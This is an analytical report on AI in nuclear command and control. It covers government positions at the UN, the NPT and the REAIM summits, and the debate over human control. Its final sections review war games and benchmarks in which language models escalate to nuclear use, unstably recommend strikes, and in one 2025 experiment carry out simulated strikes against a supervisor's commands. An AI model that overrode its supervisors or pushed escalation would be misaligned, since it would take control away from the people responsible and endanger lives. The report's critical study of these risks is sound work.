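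The disagreement over human control did not cause the conference to fail. The wording on it was gone from the text by 21 May, and on 22 May the parties still could not agree. That day they fought over a paragraph on Iran, the only one still in brackets, which mark disputed text. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused it and objected to the removal of an earlier condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

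Other disputes might also have blocked the text. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, lists late deletions of language on North Korea, the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine and arrangements for sharing nuclear weapons with allies, and describes widespread indifference to what was left. The American delegate said the United States had been ready to accept the final draft. If Iran had also accepted it and the conference had adopted it, the parties would have agreed only that they might discuss AI.

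### The launch decision or the whole command system?

China and India promise human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States also promise it over critical actions before and after that decision. Resolution 80/23 covers nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as a whole.

Suppose a state installs software in its warning system that discards faint signals as noise before any officer sees them. The state would not break a promise that covers only the launch decision, because the software doesn't make that decision. Whether it would break the French, British and American promise depends on whether filtering signals is a "critical" action, a term the three governments have never defined. Under the resolution, people must keep control and oversight of the filter.

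Governments that prefer the narrow promise have good arguments. It forbids the worst outcome, a machine that starts a nuclear war, in words anyone can understand. A government can make the promise without revealing how its command system works, and China has made it. Nobody wants officers to calculate missile trajectories by hand again. If human control of all NC3 meant human approval of every step, it could do harm. If a person had to approve routing an order around damaged links, a genuine order might not arrive in time, and a state that feared this might doubt its ability to retaliate.

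On the other side, a mistake made early in the chain may be invisible by the time it reaches a leader. The leader in the example never learns that the software discarded a signal. A promise about the last step cannot protect against this. Governments are least likely to automate that step anyway, and hardly any say they want to. The narrow promise does not cover the uses of AI that armed forces are interested in.

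The difference is smaller than it looks, because the resolution calls for "control and oversight" of systems, which need not mean approval of every action. For a message router, testing the software, monitoring its performance and being able to switch it off might be enough. But the resolution does not specify this, and a cautious defence ministry might fear the stricter reading.

China and India may plausibly have abstained because the resolution demands more than either has promised. This difference in scope is a poor explanation for why France, Britain and the United States voted against it, since their own promise already extends to information and execution, and the resolution demands something close to what they say they do.

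### What counts as control when software shapes the information?

A human decision may be a poor safeguard if the person has little information beyond what the software provides. In an invented example, a warning system raises 100 false alarms. An officer who checks each one against other evidence passes 5 to the leadership, while an officer who has come to trust the software passes on 50. The government can truthfully say that its system keeps a human in the loop in both cases, because a human reviews every alarm, but ten times as many false alarms reach the leadership in the second.

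The resolution's phrase about distorted decision-making environments refers to this problem. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* similarly argues that AI in nuclear operations will probably increase the risk of miscalculation because people lose effective control. On this view, a state needs to ensure not only that a person signs off, but also that the person has evidence that does not come from the AI software, enough time to examine it, and the freedom to refuse without ruining their career.

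Governments that expect AI to help can argue that it would increase human control. A leader with a muddled picture and four minutes to decide has little control, and software that made the picture clearer sooner would give that leader more. India's remark that AI could enhance NC3 fits this argument, as does the complaint by France, Britain and the United States about neglected benefits. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, also thought it could have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Both sides could be right about different systems, which makes it difficult to write a single rule for all of NC3.

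Russia's and India's point about definitions is therefore serious. Two governments could endorse "human control" while one means an officer with independent evidence and the other means an officer who presses a button when a light turns red. Each might then believe the other had promised more than it had, which could be worse than no promise.

Russia's version offers no way to reach the common understandings that Russia said were missing, whereas the resolution's third paragraph asks states to develop them. Russia's own phrase, "decisive human involvement and judgment", is just as undefined, yet Russia was willing to put it in an official paper. Russia might reply that the resolution has the order wrong, because its first paragraph already requires something that, according to the third, states have yet to define. The sponsors would answer that governments which insist on definitions first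 can postpone a commitment forever by never agreeing on them, while making the commitment first at least gives negotiators a reason to meet.

### Can anyone check a pledge?

Nobody outside a government can currently confirm that it is keeping its promise of human control. Satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot show what role software plays in a command centre. An inspector who examined the code would learn secrets useful to an enemy, and the government could install a different version after the inspector left. Even full access to the code would not show whether officers had stopped checking its results.

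Mexico's draft has almost no verification measures. It asks governments to publish policies and to report voluntarily, subject to their own view of national security. In the explanations of 30 October and 3 November, no state cited the lack of verification as its reason for opposing or abstaining on the draft. Verification is a weakness of any pledge, but it does not seem to have decided the votes.

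On the day it explained its abstention, India also said that a moratorium on producing fissile material, the explosive ingredient of nuclear weapons, is no substitute for a treaty because it is voluntary, reversible and not verifiable. The same is true of every state's promise about human control, including India's. A government that fears its rival has automated its command system will not feel safer because the rival publicly denies it.

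Supporters of unverified pledges can still argue that they have some value. A country's officers and legislators can cite its published doctrine when a contractor proposes to remove the human check. If a government says that people review every warning, rivals can ask how many people do so, what other sources they use and how much time they have, and can learn something from a refusal to answer. Governments may also be more likely to keep a promise if breaking it would embarrass them. These benefits are modest and depend heavily on how open a country's politics are, so a pledge restrains a democracy with an inquisitive legislature more than it restrains North Korea.

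The request to publish may have put some states off. China told the committee on 30 October, about a Japanese resolution on disarmament, that transparency should be voluntary and reflect each country's forces, policies and security situation, and it objected to attempts to make transparency a uniform standard. A state with fewer weapons has some reason to reveal less, because its deterrent depends more on concealment. China did not apply its argument about transparency to Mexico's draft on that occasion, but the argument would help explain why China abstained on a text that cited China's own promise with approval.

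### May the UN make demands of nuclear-armed states?

Russia's claim that the subject belongs mainly to states with nuclear weapons rests partly on competence. Those states know how their systems work, and only they can change them. Australia accepted some of this, saying that nuclear-armed states are ultimately responsible for managing nuclear risks and integral to any future discussion. A majority made up of states that run no nuclear command system could adopt impractical or even dangerous rules, and would not face the military consequences.

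The United States objected to UN rules more sharply in another debate that autumn. Explaining its vote against the separate resolution on military AI, it said that determining the future of AI at the UN would be "a gross violation of national ..." (quoted in Bjertén and Varella, 2025, in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a disarmament campaigners' bulletin). The joint statement on Mexico's draft does not make this argument, and Britain and France co-sponsored the military AI resolution. The sovereignty argument may help explain the American vote on Mexico's draft, but it cannot explain the British and French votes in the same way.

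States without nuclear weapons reply that a mistaken launch would harm them too. Egypt called AI in nuclear command an issue of common concern to most of the international community. The UN Charter allows the Assembly to consider principles for disarmament and arms regulation and to recommend measures, which states are free to ignore. But "demands" is a strong word for a text without legal force. A government that already keeps humans in control may resent being ordered to do so, or fear that voting in favour would concede the Assembly's right to issue further orders.

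The NPT conference offers a partial test. A majority could not have imposed the wording there, so the nuclear-weapon states would have had to adopt it themselves. If *InDepthNews* is right that only Russia opposed it, then France, Britain and the United States were willing to accept in that text roughly what they had voted against in New York six months earlier. South Korea, which had abstained on the resolution, endorsed human control at the conference. This suggests that several governments cared more about who made the demand and the text around it than about the principle. Russia objected in both places, so the forum cannot have been its only problem.

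The test is imperfect, since the wording differed as well as the forum, and France, Britain and the United States may have kept quiet because they expected Russia to object.

### Was the link to disarmament the obstacle?

The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears in three of the resolution's four operative paragraphs, and the preamble begins by calling elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. A government that relies on deterrence might well see this as a disarmament resolution that also addresses AI.

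The practical case for leaving disarmament out is that a state can want a reliable human check on false alarms without believing in a world without nuclear weapons. If the two are tied together, the state has to endorse a long-term aim to get a short-term precaution. The precaution is also more urgent, since software could enter command systems within a few years, while disarmament, if it comes at all, will take much longer.

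Supporters of the link fear that making nuclear forces safer will become a substitute for reducing them. The NPT drafts gave them some grounds for this. Sethi and Samudra report that early versions presented risk reduction as a step towards elimination, but the final one referred to "strategic risk reduction" instead. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of non-nuclear states that presses for disarmament and includes Egypt, Brazil and New Zealand, objected that disarmament should not have to wait for "so-called strategic stability". In these states' view, dropping the link would mean helping nuclear-armed states run their arsenals better and getting nothing in return.

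The link explains the votes less well than it first seems to, though. In the consensus document of the 2010 NPT conference, all five nuclear-weapon states had accepted a nearly identical sentence calling elimination the only absolute guarantee. In their joint explanation, France, Britain and the United States affirmed the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons. They rejected references to the TPNW in four other drafts, but Mexico's draft does not mention that treaty. India and China also say they favour elimination.

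The nuclear-weapon states' attitudes to disarmament may have hardened since 2010. At the 2026 conference they resisted a plain reaffirmation of their earlier promises to disarm, so they may now be less likely to support a text that contains language they once accepted as routine. But Mexico had already cut much of the disarmament content during its consultations, and still no nuclear-armed state voted for the resulting text in committee.

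## On which effects do the two groups agree, and how firm is the agreement?

Nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states agree most clearly that AI could give leaders wrong information, leave them less time to decide and cause a conflict to escalate unintentionally. Their agreement is weakest on second-strike forces, where Pakistan is almost the only state to have told the UN what effects AI might have. Most of the agreement concerns military AI in general. It is broad partly because governments rarely take a firm position on how likely a danger is or which uses of AI would be unacceptable.

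### Who has stated what

In the table below, a government counts as having stated an effect if it or one of its officials described the effect publicly, or if it voted for or endorsed a text that names the effect.

Three joint texts fill many of the cells. Resolution 80/23 is Mexico's UN text on AI in nuclear command. The other two come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). REAIM (2024), held in Seoul, produced the *Blueprint for Action*, and REAIM (2026), held in A Coruña, Spain, produced *Pathways to Action*. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 states that have endorsed *Pathways to Action*. Three have nuclear weapons (France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom), 25 are umbrella states, and the other 17 include Austria, Chile and Ireland.

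| Effect | Nuclear-armed states | Umbrella states | Other non-nuclear states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter decision time | Pakistan, United Kingdom | Australia (80/23) | Argentina; Mexico and other sponsors of 80/23 |
| Misleading or opaque output | France, Pakistan, United Kingdom; United States (Seoul) | Australia (80/23); 25 states (A Coruña) | Argentina; sponsors of 80/23 |
| Automation bias | Pakistan, United Kingdom | Australia (80/23) | Sponsors of 80/23 |
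| Cyber attack and corrupted data | France, Pakistan, Russia, United Kingdom | 25 states (A Coruña) | Sponsors of 80/23; Austria, Chile and others (A Coruña) |
| Threats to second-strike forces | Pakistan; China by implication | – | – |
| Faster conventional escalation | Pakistan, United Kingdom; escalation in general: France, United States (Seoul) | Escalation in general: 25 states (A Coruña) | Mexico; escalation in general: Austria, Chile and others (A Coruña) |
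| Better warning or verification | France, India, United Kingdom, United States | South Korea (Seoul) | Mexico, Switzerland |

A dash means that the votes, summit texts and national statements used for the table contain no evidence of the view in that group. Some governments in the group may still hold it.

The summary of governments' views in the 2025 United Nations report has a similar gap. It mentions the other six effects but not the effect on second-strike forces. The closest it comes is a suggestion that AI could shift the balance from defence to offence. The summary cannot be used to fill any of the cells, because it seldom names the states that held a view and is explicitly "without prejudice to their individual positions".

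Governments have reasons to avoid discussing the vulnerability of second-strike forces, whatever they believe about it. A nuclear-armed state that said it expected rivals to find its submarines would reveal a weakness, and a US ally that said the same about American submarines would weaken the deterrent it depends on. States that want nuclear weapons abolished would find it odd to complain that nuclear retaliation is getting harder. But they have as much reason as anyone to fear what a government might do if it expects to lose its weapons in a first strike.

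According to Su and colleagues, a House of Lords committee acknowledged in 2023 that AI could threaten second-strike capabilities and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. The committee, part of the upper house of the British Parliament, does not speak for the British government, which left the point out of its UN reply.

Two cells in the column for umbrella states rest only on Australia's vote for resolution 80/23, so the column is weaker evidence than it looks. The vote is also poor evidence of what Australia thinks about officers who trust software too much, because the resolution misdescribes automation bias.

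In autumn 2025, France, Britain and South Korea voted against the paragraph of Mexico's draft on the technical faults of AI in nuclear command. A few months later, all three endorsed the A Coruña text, which recognises "challenges related to reliability, security, resilience, unintended biases, traceability and explainability". They evidently accept that military AI has such faults, and in voting against the paragraph they were not denying that AI can mislead people. They may think that the faults matter less in nuclear command, where testing is stricter, or they may have objected to the rest of Mexico's draft.

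Su and colleagues go somewhat further than this record, writing that both groups have expressed concern about AI creating new vulnerabilities in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Pakistan and the sponsors of resolution 80/23 have clearly done so. Alongside this claim, Su and colleagues cite one government document, a 2025 working paper by the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states that includes Argentina. They cite it for the threat to NC3 from counterspace technologies, which can attack or disable satellites.

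### The summit texts

The Seoul blueprint, endorsed by more than 60 states, is the only one of the three joint texts in which members of both groups accept a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. The sentence restates the commitment that France, Britain and the United States made in 2022, calls it "especially crucial", and adds the words "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". Four nuclear-armed states endorsed this reference to disarmament, whereas none voted for resolution 80/23, which demands human control "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons. The Seoul wording includes the goal of disarmament without presenting human control as a step towards it.

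The nuclear sentence states a rule but gives no reason for it. Two paragraphs earlier, the blueprint lists risks including an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold of conflict, but it ties them to military AI in general. Nuclear command is also not among the applications it then names as deserving "particular policy attention", which are AI-enabled weapons, decision support for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. A government could therefore endorse the blueprint while believing that AI poses no special danger in nuclear command as long as people stay involved.

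The A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons. Its list of risks is close to Seoul's, with "miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation". It also has newer material, such as a warning that AI might advance faster than the methods for checking it, possibly as far as artificial superintelligence.

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds the omission unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. That explains why the summit ignored a September 2025 recommendation from REAIM's own Global Commission for a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use. It explains less well why the summit dropped the Seoul sentence, because France, Britain and Pakistan endorsed the A Coruña text and had all accepted that sentence seventeen months earlier. The organisers may have left it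 out in the hope of regaining China's endorsement, though this is a guess. China had endorsed the first summit's text in 2023 but not Seoul's, and it did not endorse the A Coruña text either.

The A Coruña text is the first REAIM document that neither China nor the United States has endorsed. At the summit, 35 of the 85 states attending signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS counted 40 endorsements three weeks later, and the Spanish list has since reached 45. Mexico, India and Israel are not on it. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, so it could not have signed at the summit.

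The fall from more than 60 endorsements to 45 is poor evidence that governments have become less worried about AI. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The United States had endorsed nearly the same list of risks in Seoul, under a different president.

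### Resolution 80/58 and the Geneva exchanges

South Korea and the Netherlands, which had begun the REAIM summits, also took military AI to the UN. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly passed their resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5 on 1 December 2025, the same day it passed Mexico's resolution on nuclear command by 118 votes to 9. Britain and France co-sponsored resolution 80/58, and China voted for it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it in committee.

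Resolution 80/58 may have received 49 more votes in favour because it asks less of states. It urges them to address the "opportunities and challenges" of military AI and sets up a three-day meeting to discuss these, but it does not ask nuclear-armed states to change how they run their command systems. The United States, which had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, explained its reversal by warning of "a global governance regime" for a critical technology. It was objecting to who makes the rules, not to anyone's account of the dangers.

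The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The agenda from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), gives the aim of the first session as "a shared baseline for discussion", starting from the Secretary-General's report. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), many governments and campaigners agreed that military AI makes unintended escalation more likely, because it speeds up decisions, leaves less time for informed human judgement and can make mistakes. Most of the discussion concerned conventional war, but some participants warned about AI in nuclear command, and many insisted that humans must make decisions on nuclear use.

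India has endorsed neither summit text, but its wording on responsibility is close to that of the Seoul text. According to NDTV, its ambassador said that accountability for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines".

Participants disagreed about remedies, which ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the United States stayed away. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that most states wanted a new UN process open to every member, and that China supported one. China also accused the United States by name of weak oversight of its AI companies, which was unusually direct. Russia would accept talks only if they worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It proposed holding them in the UN Disarmament Commission, a consensus body that the United States had prevented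 from meeting formally that year. Kenya announced that it would host the next REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

UNODA notes that Resolution 80/58 also asked it for a "written factual summary" of the exchanges for the First Committee's session that autumn. UNODA writes such a summary itself, and governments do not have to endorse it. The summary can show which concerns came up in Geneva, but including a concern does not make it an agreed position, even if many delegations raised it. The United States was absent, so it neither raised nor disputed any concerns there.

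### How much does the wording rule out?

Neither summit text clearly forbids software that merges all of a state's sensor data and shows its leader a single figure, such as "attack 85 per cent likely", but not the underlying data. Such software is close to what governments fear when they warn about opaque output and too little time. The A Coruña text says decision-support software should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", but the leader still exercises judgement after reading the figure. It also allows the degree of human involvement to vary with the operational context. The Seoul text's sentence on nuclear weapons requires human involvement in "critical" actions that inform a decision, and an officer who passes on the figure might satisfy that requirement.

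The descriptions of danger are similarly vague. A government that accepts that AI "can present risks" of miscalculation has not said how large the risk is. One government might put the chance that AI causes a nuclear crisis at 1 in 100 a year and another at 1 in a million, and both could sign a statement with that wording. They would probably not agree on how much military advantage to give up to avoid such a crisis.

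The same looseness lets the texts describe one property as both a benefit and a danger. The A Coruña text expresses hope for "more timely and better-informed decision-making". The UN summary lists speed as both an advantage and a concern. It also lists reliability and fewer errors than humans as advantages, and malfunctions and design flaws as concerns. A defence ministry that wants to use AI for early warning and a government that wants to keep AI out of it can therefore both cite the same report.

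A government that endorsed either summit text cannot consistently argue that military AI carries no risk of escalation, or that a machine is responsible for a strike. One that endorsed the Seoul text also cannot consistently argue that a fully automatic launch system is acceptable.

### Does silence count as assent?

Silence is evidence of agreement only when a government that disagreed would probably have spoken up. This condition largely holds for France, Britain and the United States, which were explaining their votes against resolution 80/23. Doubts about whether AI shortens decision time would have strengthened their case, but they complained only that the text neglected benefits. Russia's explanation is weaker evidence because Russia argued that AI and human control had no agreed definitions, so it may have seen no point in debating the effects one by one.

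The silence of North Korea and Israel is not evidence of agreement or disagreement, since neither would be expected to speak about its nuclear forces whatever it thinks of AI. The smaller non-nuclear states that sent no reply to the Secretary-General in 2025 may have lacked staff or had more urgent business in the two months allowed.

A state's endorsement of a text also may not reflect its current view. The main evidence that the United States has accepted miscalculation and escalation as risks of military AI is its endorsement of the Seoul text. The Trump administration has not withdrawn that endorsement, but it has voted against or declined to join the later texts on the subject. It has restated the policy of human control over nuclear use, but that policy concerns US conduct and doesn't show what the administration now thinks AI's effects are.

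### Do nuclear programmes reflect the shared view?

A state that took these dangers seriously could limit AI in its own nuclear forces or protect those forces against a rival's AI. The evidence for protection is somewhat better.

Su and colleagues write that nearly all nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, largely because of new technologies such as AI. They report that Pakistan has worked on missiles that carry several warheads, partly to overcome Indian missile defences that use AI. The claim about Pakistan is based on analysts' articles rather than a Pakistani government document, and more warheads would help against missile defences with or without AI. If the account is right, Pakistan is treating India's AI as a serious threat, and its response gives India a reason to build more weapons.

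Evidence of restraint is harder to find. China is thought to be building a layered warning network of satellites, long-range radars and radars that can detect stealth aircraft, with joint command posts to collect and analyse the data. India has reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy long-range warning radars. Su and colleagues stress that nobody has directly linked AI to these efforts, which could be because of caution, secrecy or because the hardware comes first. They add that many nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning, and may use more of it because they want to respond "at machine speed". The United States has said openly that it wants AI for data processing and decision support in NC3.

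A government that adds AI to a warning system may still hold the shared view if it believes that it can get the benefits and control the dangers. The American policy of keeping a human in the loop is meant to do both. But nobody has publicly identified an AI project for nuclear command that a nuclear-armed state cancelled or delayed because of the dangers it describes at the UN. Such a decision would be much stronger evidence than another signature that the state takes those dangers seriously, though it might well keep the decision secret.

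Governments may also not mean the same thing by NC3. According to Su and colleagues, in China the term mainly means the software and applications of command-and-control systems, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decisions and directing forces. If a Chinese and an American official both warned about "AI in NC3", the American might be thinking of a satellite network that the Chinese official would not count as NC3.

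### Do they mean the same by strategic stability?

The UN summary mentions strategic stability, but even nuclear-armed states use the term in several senses. Some non-nuclear states question whether strategic stability is a proper aim.

The New Agenda Coalition made this point most strongly at the 2026 review of the NPT. According to Sethi and Samudra, the coalition called the final draft's "strategic risk reduction" a "speculative approach" that would let nuclear-weapon states attach more conditions to disarmament. It argued that the duty to disarm should not depend on the security situation, "nor can we wait for a speculative state of so-called strategic stability".

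There is a strong case for this. Article VI of the NPT obliges its parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith and does not make this conditional on better relations. No government has proposed a test for when the world would be stable enough. The states that would have to disarm also do the most to determine whether relations are good. As Sethi and Samudra point out, they would be tying their obligation to a security environment that they create themselves. That would weaken the obligation, because they would largely decide when it applied.

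Another change in the NPT drafts is directly relevant to AI. In 2010 the parties expressed concern about the consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons. The wording was "the use" in the 2026 conference's third revision and "nuclear war" in the fourth. Mexico complained that this would "trivialise the use of nuclear weapons". Launching one nuclear missile because of a false alarm would be a use, but a government could argue that it was not a nuclear war. Accidental or unintended use is the danger that both groups describe most often in connection with AI, and the earlier wording covered it more clearly than the final draft does.

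The reply to the coalition is that the risks must be managed as long as the weapons exist. Even if all nine nuclear-armed states decided tomorrow to disarm, dismantling more than ten thousand warheads and checking the work would take many years, and a mistaken launch during that time would kill as many people as one today. The coalition's allies accept much of this. Resolution 80/23 demands human control until the weapons are eliminated, and the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, which includes four TPNW parties, asks for stronger crisis stability.

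Stability also matters for disarmament. If an attack would destroy each mobile launcher with probability 0.99, and a state cuts its force from 100 launchers to ten, its chance of keeping at least one falls from about 63 per cent to below 10. Ten launchers would be as secure as the hundred only if better concealment, or limits on the rival's forces, lowered the probability of destroying each one to about 0.90. A state that disarms without such protections could become more nervous as its arsenal shrinks, and AI that finds launchers would make the problem worse.

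The coalition can answer that this is a reason to reduce both sides' forces together and in a careful order, since a rival with fewer missiles has fewer to aim, but not a reason to postpone the reductions. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody makes managing the risks a condition for disarming. They conflict over how stability affects a government's motives. Defenders of deterrence expect a state that feels secure to be more willing to give up weapons, while the critics expect it to settle into what Sethi and Samudra call a "comfort zone" and keep them.

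Recent behaviour seems to support the critics. In 2026 the five nuclear-weapon states refused to plainly reaffirm the commitment they made in 2000 to eliminate their arsenals, and China has added roughly a hundred warheads a year since 2023. But these governments feel threatened by one another, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if they felt safe.

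## Does the evidence support what states agree on?

No government has published test results for AI in a nuclear warning or command system, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. They have language models play war games, observe people using automated aids, and study old false alarms and recent conventional wars. This evidence supports the fear that AI will produce misleading output fairly well, but much less of it addresses whether such output would lead to nuclear use.

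### War games with language models

The first widely cited tests date from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models in them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had each of five models play eight invented countries for a simulated fortnight, ten times in each of three scenarios. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took a nuclear action. For the other two models with safety training, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nuclear actions made up at most 0.21 per cent of the total. But GPT-3.5's eight countries took nearly 600 actions per game, so together they averaged just over one nuclear action per game in a scenario that began without any conflict. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, once gave "We have it! Let's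 use it" as its reason, and took nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with three versions of ChatGPT in the same simulated Taiwan Strait crisis. The game had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let an AI-enabled weapon do the targeting, so it is hard to call them simply more aggressive. Surprisingly, describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. A model that is insensitive to such differences would be a poor guide to what a particular foreign leader will do.

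In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published much grimmer results in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and a random accident built into the game escalated it to all-out war. The models never made any concessions, though their options ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

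The 95 per cent figure is the share of games in which either side used at least one tactical nuclear weapon at any point in up to 40 turns. AI Frontiers' sceptical commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes models as having reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which could wrongly suggest 95 per cent of decisions. In the one game where neither side used a nuclear weapon, GPT-5.2 played against itself for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

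The rules also favoured escalation. On each turn the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. None of the conditions for winning or losing involved civilian deaths. A model that used tactical weapons may therefore have been playing the game well, which is different from misjudging a crisis. More worrying is how much one model's behaviour changed with the scenario. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, so a developer who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. (The deadline set when the game would end. It did not give the model less time to think, so this result is not evidence about shorter decision times.)

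### Leaders and advisers

In Payne's games, models played against each other and their choices took effect immediately. No government says it wants that arrangement. A model that advises can do harm only if a person accepts its advice, so the rate at which models use nuclear weapons when playing leaders does not measure how likely a model is to persuade a president to use them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on twelve models in which simulated nuclear strikes went ahead against a supervisor's commands. That is a good reason to keep such systems away from launch controls, but it has little bearing on a model that can only advise.

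*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the more likely arrangement, in which a model recommends a course of action. The researchers are from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision software for the US government. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, varied the country and the wording, and collected 380,560 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

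Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, also used models as advisers and got nearly the opposite result. Nine models advised a country on the last move of a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game with no possibility of retaliation. The instructions didn't mention civilians. Four of the nine models recommended launching in at least 83 per cent of runs in every scenario and language, even when their side was already winning. Claude Opus 4.6, asked in English, recommended launching only when its side was losing, and then did so 90 per cent of the time. Touchent used a board game because several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch.

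GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 tests.

| Test | Role of the model | Reward for going nuclear | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Leader, over many turns | Territory for the more forceful side | Used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser, one multiple-choice question | None | Recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers on escalation |
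| Touchent | Adviser, final move of a board game | Certain victory | Recommended launching in 93 to 100 per cent of runs |

The design of the test evidently matters more than the model. This weakens Nazir and Imtiaz's claim in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that Payne's games "proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo", the norm against using nuclear weapons. It equally weakens any claim that the 2 per cent figure proves models are safe. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and nobody knows how often experts would recommend a nuclear threat in the same scenarios.

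### Unstable advice

The adviser tests consistently show that the advice is unstable. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, changing only the order of the options. The models gave the same answer all five times for 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, some answers were nuclear threats or strikes and others were not. If five staff officers separately asked the same model what to do, they would often get different advice, and an officer who asked only once could not tell that the advice varied.

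Details that should not matter strategically also changed the answers. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Telling it to reason in English, which it was presumably doing already, raised the English figure to 93 per cent. Answers also varied with the country being advised. Jensen and colleagues found that, on average across models, 31 per cent of answers for North Korea included nuclear threats or strikes, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, since countries have different doctrines. A quarter of the answers for China that the researchers read closely cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

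Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, find the same sensitivity encouraging. They partly repeated the 2024 game with one small model, Mistral 7B, chosen because it had little safety training. When they told it to think through ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

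They do show that a careful user can restrain a model with an instruction of under 50 words. But the game did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. An equally short instruction could presumably make a model less restrained. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, DeepSeek's share of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points, but five of the eight models showed no significant change.

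### Do people trust machines too much?

Unstable advice can do harm because people don't always check the advice they receive, according to evidence Horowitz reviews. In one laboratory experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants an automated aid for a monitoring task. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who had it did worse than those who worked without one. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong advice when their training and completely accurate instruments contradicted it.

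That experiment is more than 25 years old and did not involve modern AI. Horowitz and his colleague Lauren Kahn have since studied how people use AI in national security tasks. They found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to be overconfident and to show automation bias, while greater knowledge and experience made this less likely. This suggests that training warning crews would help. The finding is more worrying for presidents and prime ministers, who may have used such a system only in a few exercises.

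The closest real case to missile warning comes from the 2003 Iraq war, when American Patriot air-defence units shot down friendly aircraft. Horowitz attributes this to false confidence in the system that identified aircraft as friend or foe. The crews had seconds to act on a machine's label for something they could not see, and a missile-warning officer might face the same situation. His other example, the 2009 Air France crash, fits less well. He says the pilots trusted the autopilot over their own judgement, but it had disconnected minutes before the crash and the crew were flying by hand.

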